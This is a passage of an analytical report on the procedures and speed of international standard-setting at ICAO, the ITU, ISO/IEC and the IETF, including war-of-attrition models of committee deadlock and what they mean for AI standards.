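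Very little of the delay came from voting. The Commission did its final review of a large set of drone amendments in autumn 2023, the Council adopted the operating standards in March 2024, and they took effect that July. Even if ICAO had skipped the Council vote and the period for disapproval, the operating standards would still have had to wait for the other packages.

The United States had identified the wider problem in 2022, arguing that some of ICAO's applicability dates had been unachievable from the outset, such as those for cockpit recorders that store 25 hours of sound. ICAO can change a published date only through another amendment. The United States suggested that ICAO issue immature rules as Recommended Practices before turning them into Standards, and split broad standards into narrower ones with staggered dates. The drone packages show the risk of splitting standards, since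 a narrow standard may be useless until the others arrive. The Commission has since become wary of this. According to IFATCA (2025), the Commission was fairly happy with the content of one amendment to ICAO's flight procedures but held it back until it could see a related package on air traffic management.

Late in 2025, ICAO's Council asked the Commission to examine the problem of applicability dates more generally. Airlines want more flexibility. African Pilot's *High expectations for 42nd ICAO Assembly* reports that their trade association, IATA, asked for realistic dates that ICAO can adjust if there are global disruptions. The Council of the European Union put more weight on predictability and wanted ICAO to spot difficulties before it sets a date. An airline that has already paid for new equipment might well agree, because a postponement rewards competitors that waited.

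### Attempts to go faster

In 2019 the Assembly passed Resolution A40-27, on innovation in aviation, which led the Council to ask how ICAO's procedures could keep pace with new technology. ICAO's *Report on the Implementation of Assembly Resolution A40-27* (2022) lists the results. Many were forums, fairs and talks that connected innovators with ICAO. At one forum, industry leaders asked for standards that set a required level of performance without prescribing the technical solution. The main change to the procedure itself was a pilot project called direct submission.

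Since 1 January 2024, direct submission has let a state, or an international organisation on ICAO's list of invited bodies, send in a finished proposal. To qualify, the material must be mature, used by at least one state, written into the regulations of at least one state, and suitable for the whole world. ICAO's staff check the proposal and make a recommendation, and the Commission decides whether to accept the proposal. The staff or a panel then put an accepted proposal into ICAO's format, and it goes to preliminary review.

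Direct submission replaces the stages in which someone proposes a subject and a panel drafts the text. The consultation, final review, two-thirds vote, disapproval period and right to file differences stay the same, so states keep all their formal powers. However, they lose some influence over the first draft, because a panel brings together experts from several countries before those countries have settled their positions, whereas a direct submission arrives with one country's solution already worked out. The Commission can reduce this loss by sending the text to a panel, but that uses up some of the time saved.

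For the trial, the Commission chose a rule on wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft that can endanger the next aircraft. The rule spaces aircraft by time instead of distance. IFATCA wrote that the trial "went really well" but did not say how much time it saved. One success on a subject some states already understood is modest evidence that the method would work for a new technology.

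Formalising the process was harder than trying it. In the Commission's session of May and June 2023, a few members raised so many questions about direct submission that the discussion took up three three-hour meetings. They asked who could submit, why ICAO's staff rather than the Commission would make the first assessment, what would happen to proposals the staff rejected, and whether a panel should always see the text. IFATCA complained that this debate and another one delayed other work, some of it more urgent. Its liaison officer thought the Commission should treat the scheme as an experiment, since both the Commission and the states could still reject any proposal later. By the autumn the dispute had faded, possibly because everyone had already made their arguments.

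The members' questions had some merit, because whoever makes the first assessment has considerable control over the agenda, and a large state or a manufacturers' association is better placed than a small state to prepare a finished proposal. The final process partly addresses this concern by letting ICAO's staff contact the submitter during the assessment only to clarify technical points, and by requiring them to tell the Commission when they do.

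The entry conditions also limit how useful direct submission is for AI. The route can speed the spread of a rule that a state has already adopted and put to use, but ICAO cannot use it to act before any state has regulated. A further criterion is that proposals should be technology neutral, which might be a problem for a standard written specifically for neural networks.

ICAO worked much faster during the pandemic. In spring 2020 the Council set up an Aviation Recovery Task Force, which produced its first recommendations and health guidance for airlines and airports within weeks. According to ICAO, industry leaders praised the task force's speed and wanted it to be a model for future global crises.

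The task force was fast partly because it issued guidance instead of amending Annexes. Guidance needs no two-thirds vote or period for disapproval, and states can ignore it without filing a difference. It also helped that most of the world's airliners were grounded, so governments and companies urgently wanted the same thing, and that many of the measures, such as masks and cleaning, required no new aircraft equipment. Ordinary worries about the pace of AI have not created similar agreement, though an AI accident that grounded fleets around the world might. Even then, ICAO would still have to write the binding standards after issuing guidance.

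### How far AI has got

AI has barely appeared in the amendment procedure so far. According to IFATCA, states discussed advanced automation and AI at the Assembly of September and October 2025 but reaffirmed that air traffic management should stay centred on people. IFATCA represents controllers and has an interest in that reading. IFATCA's list of the Annex amendments that the Commission took up for preliminary review in its two sessions between May and November 2025 includes nothing on AI, although some of the proposed applicability dates extend to 2035. Panels may be studying the subject but not have a draft ready. The upcoming events shown with ICAO's *OPS Section Annexes and PANS* include a 2027 symposium on AI in aviation, where participants can share ideas but cannot adopt standards.

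If a state proposed an AI standard in December 2026 and ICAO took its usual two years to prepare it, the text would be ready at the end of 2028. The Council could adopt it in its winter session in early 2029, and it could apply from November 2029. By then, a time horizon that doubled every four months would have grown about 430-fold, though certification would keep most of that added capability from being used in cockpits and control towers.

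States might prefer to wait for the next Air Navigation Conference, a large technical meeting due in October 2027. The idea of reviewing ICAO's standard-making process came partly from an earlier conference. Allowing two years from the 2027 conference would put the vote in early 2030 and the applicability date in November 2030. A proposal made now would become applicable at roughly the same time if it moved at the pace of Amendment 63.

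ICAO could move faster if it started with a finished text. Recent changes to the rules for text messages between pilots and controllers went out for consultation in 2025, reached the Council in March 2026 and had an applicability date of 26 November 2026. If a fully drafted AI proposal entered preliminary review in the first half of 2027 and followed the same schedule, it could apply from November 2028. That is probably the earliest realistic date under the normal procedure. Direct submission would also require a state to have adopted the rule and put it to use. A state that wanted to build on ED-324, the draft industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, would have to wait for the final text.

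These dates suit a narrow standard, such as one for a single piece of software that advises pilots. A general standard for AI would involve airworthiness, crew licensing, air traffic management and safety management, as the drone standards did. If a panel were set up today and its standard took as long as the drone standards, counting from the creation of their panel to their planned applicability date, the AI standard would become applicable in 2043.

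## How the ITU approves a Recommendation

The ITU approves most of its standards in about two months, far faster than ICAO, and by March 2025 it had published about 120 on AI. But the two months start only after experts have finished a draft, and standards with policy or regulatory implications must go through a slower process. The conferences that decide what the ITU works on are held only every four years.

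### Conferences, study groups and focus groups

The Plenipotentiary Conference is the ITU's highest body. It elects the leadership and adopts strategic and financial plans for the next four years. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, also held every four years, directs ITU-T, the ITU's standards branch. The time between two assemblies is called a study period, and the current one runs from 2025 to 2028.

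The assembly sets up study groups and gives each a field, such as security or multimedia. In its rules of procedure, the ITU (2022) defines a Recommendation as the answer to all or part of a "Question", which describes an area of work. Study groups can propose new Questions between assemblies, but normally at least four member states or Sector Members must first commit to supporting the work, for example by supplying an editor or hosting meetings. A study group can therefore respond to a new kind of AI without waiting for the next assembly, if the subject falls within its mandate.

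Focus groups do preparatory work for study groups, such as collecting examples, comparing terms and drafting material, but they cannot approve a Recommendation. In March 2026 the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) listed new focus groups on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, and on communication networks designed around AI. A focus group lets experts start before anyone knows exactly what needs a standard. But a study group then has to turn the results into a draft and take it through approval, so using a focus group can lengthen the cycle.

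### From four years to two months

Until 1988, ITU-T approved Recommendations only at the assembly that ended each four-year study period. A committee that finished a draft just after an assembly had to wait almost four years for the next one. If committees finished drafts at an even rate, the average wait was two years. *ITU-T accelerates standards process* (Gardner, 2002) gives the typical approval times that followed. Gardner worked for a fibre-optics company and led technical work in an ITU-T group as a rapporteur.

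| Period | Typical time to approve a Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Until 1988 | Approval only at the end of the four-year study period |
| 1989–1993 | Two years |
| 1993–1996 | 18 months |
| 1996–2000 | Nine months |
| Since 2001 | About two months, under the Alternative Approval Process |

The ITU's *Standards approval* describes a later improvement, from an average of about four years until the mid-1990s to two years until 1997, but its figures include publication time. It gives the current average as two months and the minimum as five weeks. Gardner counted more than 100 approvals in 2001, the first year of the new process. Of these, 59% took less than eight weeks and 78% less than twelve.

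Much of the time saved came from electronic documents, which let members review a draft without waiting for a meeting. The ITU cannot cut that much time again, because only two months remain.

### The Alternative Approval Process

Recommendation A.8, which appears in the ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023), sets out the rules for the fast route. The process begins with "consent", when a study group or one of its working parties agrees at a meeting that a draft is mature enough. The director of ITU-T's secretariat then posts the final edited text and announces the last call, four weeks in which member states and Sector Members can comment. Members that oppose the draft should give their reasons and suggest changes. If nobody comments, or the comments only point out typing errors, the ITU considers the Recommendation approved.

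A more substantial comment stops this automatic approval. If a study group meeting is due soon, the chair can send the draft there. Otherwise, experts try to resolve the comments by email or in meetings, and the revised text goes through an additional review of three weeks. If this review produces no further substantial comments, the text passes.

If it does, the study group has to decide at a meeting. Members first try to reach unopposed agreement. If they fail, the Recommendation still passes if no more than one of the member states present opposes it. A state can ask for four more weeks to consider the text, and a member that has doubts but does not want to block it can have them recorded in an attached note.

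Silence counts as agreement during the last call, as it does in ICAO's disapproval period, but objections carry far more weight at the ITU. Once the ICAO Council has adopted an amendment, 97 states must disapprove to stop it. At the ITU, a comment from one state or company prevents automatic approval, and two states can block a text at the meeting. Companies cannot vote, but their objections can slow a draft and force others to respond. Four weeks is little time for a ministry with few engineers to study a technical text, so some members may stay silent because they never read the draft.

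A.8 also discourages quick revisions. Members should not normally seek to amend an approved text for a reasonable period, usually at least two years. The exceptions are amendments that add to the earlier agreement without changing it, and cases where significant errors or omissions are found. This stability helps manufacturers that have built equipment to a standard, but is less helpful for an AI test, which may become too easy for models well within two years. A study group might argue that a test every leading model passes has a significant omission, but A.8 does not settle whether that would count.

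### Texts with policy or regulatory implications

Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications must go through the Traditional Approval Process, which takes about nine months. A study group first "determines" that the draft is mature. The ITU then asks member states whether the group may consider the text for approval at its next meeting, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. At that meeting, the member states present must approve the text without opposition. Recommendations have the same status whichever approval process they go through.

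The latest edition of A.8 itself went through the traditional approval process. ITU-T's advisory group determined the text on 2 June 2023, and the ITU (2024) gives the approval date as 26 January 2024, nearly eight months later. The new edition clarified copyright clearance, adjusted some rules on deadlines and references, and redrew a diagram, but it kept the steps of the fast process the same.

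If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 1.4-fold in two months and 4.8-fold in nine. The standards that matter most for governing AI are also likely to take the slower route. A data format for AI in a mobile network can use the fast process, but a Recommendation on which dangerous capabilities developers should test for before release, or when they should report an accident to a government, would be hard to present as free of policy implications.

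A single member state can also move a draft from the fast process to the slow, traditional one (TAP) by declaring, when the draft reaches a study group meeting, that it has policy or regulatory implications. A.8 does not require the state to prove this, and doubt is enough. The ITU's *About AAP* lists "Moved to TAP" among the outcomes it records for drafts.

Governments want this control because, under WTO rules, a text might later shape a state's legislation even if that state missed the four-week last call. Using the fast route for safety standards would save about seven months but make some governments less willing to accept the result.

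The time saved would also be small compared with the whole standards cycle. In its 2025 report on AI governance, the ITU writes that traditional procedures often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication and cannot keep pace with AI agents. If approval takes two of those months, abolishing it would shorten the cycle by only 6 to 11%. Experts spend most of the remaining time on drafting, when they have to settle their disagreements.

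### A benchmark for foundation models

One of the ITU's AI standards, F.748.44, went from registration to approval in under nine months. It describes how to test foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

The ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) shows that the project entered ITU-T's work programme on 19 June 2024 and lists four editors. That October, ITU-T's assembly approved a merger of two study groups (Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, 2024). The project finished in the merged group, Study Group 21, which met in January 2025. The ITU's *Consent* (2025) shows that the secretariat posted the text for consent on 23 January. The group consented the next day, though members may well have seen earlier drafts. The last call brought no changes, and the text was approved on 16 March.

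The project took 270 days, 219 before consent and 51 after. At METR's January 2026 estimate of 131 days per doubling, the time horizon doubled about twice in that time. The 270 days exclude any work the editors did before registering the project. Even so, the project shows that the ITU can produce an AI standard in much less than 18 months when few members object.

F.748.44 sets requirements for six properties of a model: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. It provides for both automated and manual evaluation. According to the ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the test data include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty.

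The six properties are still relevant because they are general. Buyers still want to know whether a model reasons well and gives reliable answers, and testers can presumably write harder questions without amending the standard. But this generality also makes results less informative, because two laboratories could follow the framework with questions of very different difficulty.

The standard's reliance on questions and answers has dated more. When the ITU approved it, the best models could complete software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. They can now complete tasks that take about a week, using tools and making many decisions. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model can do this, or whether it might delete someone's files in the process. The standard's table of contents has no heading for tool use, long tasks or dangerous abilities such as hacking.

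The ITU has covered some of these subjects in separate standards. The AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* lists F.748.46, on requirements and evaluation methods for AI agents, which also dates from March 2025. F.748.77, a general framework for assessing foundation models, followed in December and covers accuracy, reliability, security and interactivity. Its approval took 58 days from consent. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, the ITU published it on 11 March 2026, almost three months after approving it. The two-month figure for approval therefore excludes both the time before consent and the time between approval and publication.

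That same December, Study Group 17, which works on security, told other committees that it had started work on guidelines for a security benchmark (ITU, *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB*, 2025). New documents like these avoid the two-year restraint on amendments, but a company testing one model may have to work out how several standards, written by different groups at different times, fit together.

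### What the ITU's AI standards cover

*Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, by ITU deputy secretary-general Lamanauskas, gives a count of 120 published AI standards and 130 in development. The text is based on a speech of 17 March 2025, the day after the approval of F.748.44. A year later, the ITU reported more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. The second total is broader, so the two figures do not show how fast the number of standards grew. They also do not show how many companies use the standards.

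Much of the work applies AI to communication networks. Y.3172, for example, describes how to build machine learning into 5G networks, and Y.3173 gives a way to rate how intelligent a network is. Other groups work on predicting speech quality, monitoring the radio spectrum and measuring AI's environmental impact.

Study Group 21 works on a wider range of subjects because so many products use sound, images or video. Its standards cover data annotation, software that monitors drivers' behaviour, AI-generated code in multimedia applications, and foundation models for phones and robots. It also works with ISO and the IEC on JPEG AI, an image format that uses machine learning. Another ITU standard, F.781.2, deals with the quality of medical software that uses AI.

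Study Group 17's work on AI agents is closer to current concerns about frontier models. It covers security threats, trust and ways for agents to identify themselves. Companies whose agents deal with each other may want a common way to check identities, so they might adopt a standard for this even if no law requires it.

The study group work that the ITU described to its Council in 2026 does not include limits on dangerous capabilities, conditions for releasing a frontier model or rules for AI that developers use internally. Publishing more standards on networks and multimedia would not cover these subjects.

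Lamanauskas argues that technical standards are "agile, swift and flexible" and keep up with private-sector innovation, while legal frameworks change slowly. F.748.44 supports the claim about speed, at least for a voluntary text that met little resistance. It is weaker evidence for standards on contested subjects, where governments would probably insist on the traditional process.

### Mandates from New Delhi and Doha

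The last standardisation assembly met in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024. In Resolution 101, the ITU (2024) told study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies. It also told them to review and update their AI Recommendations periodically as technology progresses, but did not say how often.

Some members had wanted a stronger emphasis on safety. APT's *New Res (AI)* gives the title of an Asia-Pacific proposal, apparently for the same assembly, for ITU-T to work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". China led the proposal, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The adopted title omits safety, and the resolution mentions trustworthiness only in its preamble. Both versions covered only AI in telecommunications and related technologies, so even the proposal would not have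 given ITU-T a general mandate over frontier models.

The Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. At the opening, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin asked delegates to help countries deal with technologies that are advancing faster than institutions can adapt (Xinhua, *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide*, 2026). Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions (CircleID, *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*).

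*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities that governments agreed for the ITU's work on AI. The ITU is to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and best practices that make communication technologies more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. These priorities do not include a faster approval process.

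Before the conference, members submitted six proposals to revise Resolution 214, the ITU's resolution on AI. The United States wanted the most radical changes, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece on CircleID by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The US proposal would have replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. Such a ban would rule out many of the AI standards that would otherwise need the traditional process. The agreed priorities still refer to AI, but the ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public cannot yet see whether any of the proposed limits were adopted.

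The next standardisation assembly is due in 2028 and the next Plenipotentiary Conference in 2030. Until the assembly meets, study groups will work under instructions written ten months before GPT-5 was released.

The assembly's rules of procedure also govern the choice between the two approval routes. The ITU has scheduled the next revision of these rules for 2028 and gives the work low priority. Members could change the details of the fast process sooner, for example by shortening the last call, because the advisory group can revise A.8 between assemblies. The last time it did so, approving the new text took nearly eight months.

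## Why consensus takes time and what it secures

Most of the time it takes to set a standard by consensus is spent before anyone asks for a decision. A strict rule for agreement need not make approval slow, because it gives members a reason to settle their disputes, or drop the subject, before that point. Two governments can stop a draft Recommendation at an ITU study group meeting, while an ICAO standard can pass with 12 of the Council's 36 members voting against it. Yet the ITU approves most finished drafts in about two months, less time than ICAO takes to consult its members on a draft and vote.

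### What counts as agreement

Under the ISO and IEC directives, sustained opposition prevents consensus only if it concerns substantial issues and comes from an "important part of the concerned interests" (quoted in Farrell and Simcoe, 2009, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*). A committee must also try to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus therefore doesn't require unanimity, but someone, usually the chair, has to judge which objections are substantial and which interests are important.

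If objections remain, member bodies can overrule them by vote. At least 75% of those voting must approve a draft international standard, according to ISO (2026). If the only voters were the 45 participating countries in SC 42, the AI subcommittee, 12 of them could block a draft.

| Body and route | What agreement requires | Smallest group that can block a text |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | No sustained opposition on substantial issues, then a 75% vote | Just over a quarter of the members voting |
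| ICAO | A two-thirds vote of the Council, after states have commented | 13 of 36 Council members, or afterwards 97 of 193 states |
| ITU, fast route | No substantive comments, or near-unanimity at a meeting | Two member states at the meeting |
| ITU, traditional route | No opposition from the member states present | One member state at the meeting |

A vote can therefore end a dispute at ISO and ICAO, and on the ITU's fast route if only one state holds out, but not on the ITU's traditional route. Governments want to keep it that way. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT, 2020) proposed restricting late changes of route, arguing that they undermine the fast process. It still wanted states to be able to ask for a change of route when a text has policy or regulatory implications.

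### A model of deadlock

Suppose two companies back rival drafts, and the committee cannot proceed until one gives way. Each would rather have the other's draft than no standard. A company gains W if the committee adopts its draft and L if it adopts the other, and every month of deadlock costs the company c in salaries, travel and lost sales.

Standards bodies discourage companies from paying each other to give way, partly because competition authorities might object. Farrell and Simcoe add that firms might submit weak proposals just to be paid to withdraw them. If technical compromise has also failed, each company can only choose how long to hold out. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner first applied the idea to standards committees in 1988.

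Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes, solves the simplest version, in which both sides know the stakes. Let λ be the rate at which company B gives way, so that the chance of its doing so in a short time dt is λ dt. If company A holds out for that time, it pays c dt and has a chance λ dt of gaining W − L, the difference between winning and losing. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, A would always wait a little longer. If it were smaller, A would give way at once. A is willing to do either only if the two are equal:

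c dt = λ(W − L) dt, so λ = c/(W − L)

The same reasoning applies to B, so in the symmetric equilibrium both companies give way at this rate. The deadlock ends as soon as either of them does, which happens at the combined rate of 2λ. When an event has a constant rate, the average wait for it is one divided by that rate:

expected delay = 1/(2λ) = (W − L)/(2c)

If the stake W − L equals 24 months of waiting costs, at c per month, each company has a chance of about 1 in 24 of giving way in any month. The chance that one of them gives way is then about 1 in 12 per month, so the expected delay is 12 months, though a deadlock has about a 14% chance of lasting two years. On average each company spends 12c on waiting, so together they spend 24c, equal to the whole stake. Neither does better on average than if it had given way on the first day.

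The expected delay depends only on the ratio of stake to waiting cost, so it would stay the same if faster progress in AI doubled both. A quicker ballot would change neither, so it would not shorten this kind of deadlock, although it would save time once the deadlock ended.

The model also assumes that waiting hurts both sides, which is plausible for a standard that connects products but often wrong for a safety standard. A developer that would have to pay for extra tests under either draft may gain from every month without a standard, in which case it has no reason to give way. Levin also considers a version in which each side has a small chance of being a party that never gives way. If the two sides are otherwise alike, the one with less at stake may then concede immediately for fear that its opponent will never do so, which means a reputation for stubbornness can be valuable.

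The basic game also has equilibria in which one side gives way at once because it expects the other side never to, so no time is wasted. Farrell and Simcoe think these are likely where everyone sees one company as the natural leader, as IBM once was in computers. So an uncontested last call, such as the one for the ITU's benchmark for foundation models, may mean that everyone agreed or that those who disagreed saw no point in fighting.

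### When holding out is informative

Farrell and Simcoe (2012) examine whether delay helps a committee identify the better proposal. In their model, each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's, and everyone benefits more from a better standard. A company with a strong proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal wins.

How long that selection takes depends on what they call vested interest, v = (W − L)/L, which measures how much more winning is worth than losing. When v is close to zero, the better proposal wins almost immediately. When v is large, choosing at random at the outset may be better, because the committee spends years finding out which of two good texts is slightly better.

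They then add a neutral party that cannot see the quality of the proposals but can end the dispute by tossing a coin. It should wait while the average quality of the proposals that could still be in contention exceeds (1 + v) times the quality of a proposal whose sponsor is about to concede. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If winning is worth 50% more than losing (v = 0.5), the neutral party should step in once it can infer that both proposals score above 50. If winning is worth three times as much as losing (v = 2), it should step in once it can infer that both score above 20, accepting a greater risk of choosing the worse text to save time.

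Members with no stake in either draft can play this role if the rules let them outvote the two sides. ISO's 75% threshold and ICAO's two-thirds rule allow this, but the ITU's traditional route does not. Neutral votes are less useful when a government objects because a rule conflicts with its laws, since outvoting the government would not change those laws.

The selection also works only if the backers of better proposals are willing to hold out longer. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often more eager than large ones to have any standard at all, so the contest may favour large firms' proposals. A company with a permanent standards department can outlast a start-up that has a better proposal but needs a standard this year.

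### Evidence from internet standards

The best quantitative evidence that private stakes slow committees comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that run the internet. Under its "rough consensus" process, a working group's chair judges whether well over half of the active participants support a draft, and the wider community can then comment. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, a manuscript of an article published in 2012, studied the IETF as the internet became a business. Private-sector participants made up about half of the IETF in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001.

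Simcoe collected 2,601 proposals that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision. Simcoe measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of the internet domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

A simple comparison of commercial and academic groups could mislead, because commercial groups might have harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used a second kind of IETF document as a control. These documents describe ideas or experiments and go through the same publication process, often in the same groups, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards. Companies have little reason to fight over them. The core of the analysis is this equation:

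T = αS + βD + τ(S × D) + controls

T is the number of days a document took, S is 1 for a standard and 0 for a control document, and D is the commercial share in percentage points. β measures any delay that affects all documents in commercial groups, and τ measures the extra delay for standards.

The main estimate of τ, from 773 standards and 393 control documents, is 7.8 days per percentage point of commercial share, with a standard error of 1.9. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of additional deliberation for a typical standard. Simcoe's other estimates range from 5.4 days, when comparing similar documents within the same working group, to 12.3 days, when correcting for the possibility that authors moved contested drafts onto the unendorsed track. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain.

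The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, where technology was changing fastest, and weak or absent for some of the internet's older foundations. AI, like those applications, is changing fast. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors had an extra delay of about five months relative to the control documents, though this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since they cannot offer a patent licence or return a favour in another committee.

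These figures do not test the formula (W − L)/(2c) directly. In Simcoe's own model, the parties can make concessions and the technology can improve while they talk, so some delay is worthwhile. Both models predict longer delays when winning matters more. In earlier drafts of the study, standards that took longer received more citations. That could mean delay improves quality, but important standards probably attract both more citations and more fighting.

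### Disagreements that waiting cannot settle

Companies in the IETF usually disagreed about whose technology to use, while committees on AI also disagree about what the technology should do. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in large language models as the case for their 50 interviews because it is an established policy problem that newer models have complicated, but they do not present it as representative of all AI standards. They interviewed people who write standards, people in competing organisations, and people who use standards in government and business, partly because standards-makers have an interest in defending their own institutions.

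One interviewee gave the example of the American four-fifths rule, under which hiring may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer accepts 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is a warning sign under the rule. The interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. Two governments that disagree about this are not backing better and worse solutions to the same problem, so holding out would not reveal which is right.

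Committees can reach agreement by leaving out contested questions. An ISO and IEC technical report on bias, TR 24027, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. That gives engineers something they can measure in any country, but a company still has to decide which differences between groups are unfair.

Roberts and Ziosi say that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. Some of this time goes to repeated discussion. Interviewees said that many participants could not attend consistently, and that newcomers reopened points the group had nearly agreed on. Others slowed the work because they did not fully understand the procedure. One interviewee estimated that a person needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with it. On a two-year project, someone who joined on the first day would reach that point with less than six months left.

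Unlike a war of attrition, this delay benefits nobody, and a tie-breaking vote would do little to reduce it. Roberts and Ziosi recommend better training and small, continuing grants, which would let the same people stay until the work is finished. Interviews cannot show how many months this would save. Excluding newcomers would presumably save time too, but they may be the only participants from the groups a standard affects.

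### Grounds for accepting a standard

A standard is legitimate to the extent that the people it binds or affects have reason to accept it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from having a say in the rules, directly or through representatives, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve the problems people want solved. Vivien Schmidt, an American political scientist, later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-makers are open, accountable and competent in their work, and whether outsiders can follow it.

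Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may tolerate a mediocre rule they helped write, or a good one that experts wrote without them. But a sound procedure cannot make up for a lack of both input and output, and a corrupt or biased one can discredit an otherwise acceptable rule.

The WTO committee's six principles for international standards cover all three kinds.

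| Principle | What it asks of a standards body |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make work programmes, drafts and results easy to find, and allow time for written comments |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Give members a meaningful chance to contribute, and do not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions |
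| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs, markets and technological change, and review obsolete standards |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries overcome obstacles to taking part |

The principles can conflict. A longer comment period makes the process more open but may make the resulting standard less relevant. The committee did not define when a standard is too late. If a body skipped consultation to keep up with AI, its standards would risk losing the weight that WTO rules give to international standards.

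Consensus also helps to get a voluntary standard used. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) suggests that broad support for a text signals that members intend to adopt it. It cites research showing that when companies disclosed patents to a standards body, other patents cited them more often once the body had endorsed the technology. A company may also find a text it spent two years shaping easier to apply than one written by others. For AI safety, this benefit depends on the leading developers taking part, and several have been largely absent.

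### Who takes part

Open rules do not ensure equal participation. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, but 86% of the proposals in Simcoe's sample had an author with a .com address, while 18% had one with a university (.edu) address and 8% had one with a .org address. SC 42 admits national bodies from around the world, but its 45 participating countries are only about a quarter of ISO's membership.

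Cost is a large part of the explanation. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year to take part in one standards body. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 such bodies in 2003, which at that rate would have cost each company more than $7.5 million a year. There are so many AI standards that anyone with less money can take part in only some of the work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects.

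Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that civil society groups, small and medium-sized firms, and countries in the Global South were under-represented. One said that large technology companies pay specialists to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Several said that delegations from richer countries were far larger and more active, and that members from the Global South often abstained.

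A country that abstains can in effect leave the decision to others. Under ISO's supplement to the directives, abstentions did not count in any vote, so a draft could reach the 75% threshold on the votes of the countries that had the staff to follow it. The supplement also provided for "twinning", in which two national bodies work together so that one can build up its expertise. Rossi (2026) announced in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that one set of rules for ISO and the IEC would replace the supplement on 5 October 2026.

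Unequal participation may lengthen disputes. Farrell and Simcoe point out that when attending is expensive, firms that strongly favor a particular solution are more likely to attend than those that would accept any reasonable one, which leaves the committee with fewer neutral votes. Wider participation could therefore speed up some decisions, although the interviews suggest that it slows others when new participants lack time and training. Paying a consumer group to follow one committee from start to finish would avoid much of that problem.

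On this evidence, it is only partly true that consensus gives everyone a say. Consensus gives every participant some power to delay a text, and in intergovernmental bodies it protects small states that attend. It does little for people who cannot afford to attend or whose national delegation has other priorities.

### Late standards and tests for the remedies

Critics can also object that a fair procedure is of little use if the standard is published after the models it covers have left the market. This objection is strong for detailed tests of what a model can do, because these quickly become outdated. Schmidt's argument implies that a good procedure cannot make up for a test that no longer measures anything useful.

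The war-of-attrition model supports the objection because its companies count only their own waiting costs. In the worked example, they fight for an average of 12 months over a stake of 24c. If the lack of a standard also costs the public 10c a month, the public loses 120c, five times the stake. An outside deadline could therefore be justified even if every committee member opposed it.

The objection is weaker for standards that go out of date slowly, because another six months of consultation may do little harm and may persuade more governments to adopt the text. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want standards bodies to concentrate on well-established problems and leave detailed testing to faster institutions.

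Whether a remedy saves time at an acceptable price depends on what happens to the protections that consensus is meant to provide. Three questions cover most of them:

- **Who had a voice?** People should be able to influence a text before its main choices are fixed. An invitation to comment on a finished draft counts for less, and so does a seat that only large firms can afford to use.
- **Who can object?** Those whom the standard binds or affects need a way to stop it, delay it, opt out or at least receive a reasoned answer. The time allowed has to be long enough for a small ministry to read the text.
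- **Who can check the result?** Outsiders should be able to find out whether a standard works on current models and have a way to get it corrected if it does not. A standard that is out of date on arrival fails here, however many countries approved it.

By these tests, ICAO's direct submission route gives participants less say but keeps their right to object. The ITU's benchmark for foundation models does poorly on checking because buyers cannot reliably compare scores from different laboratories.

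## Attempts to shorten the procedure at ISO and in the European Union

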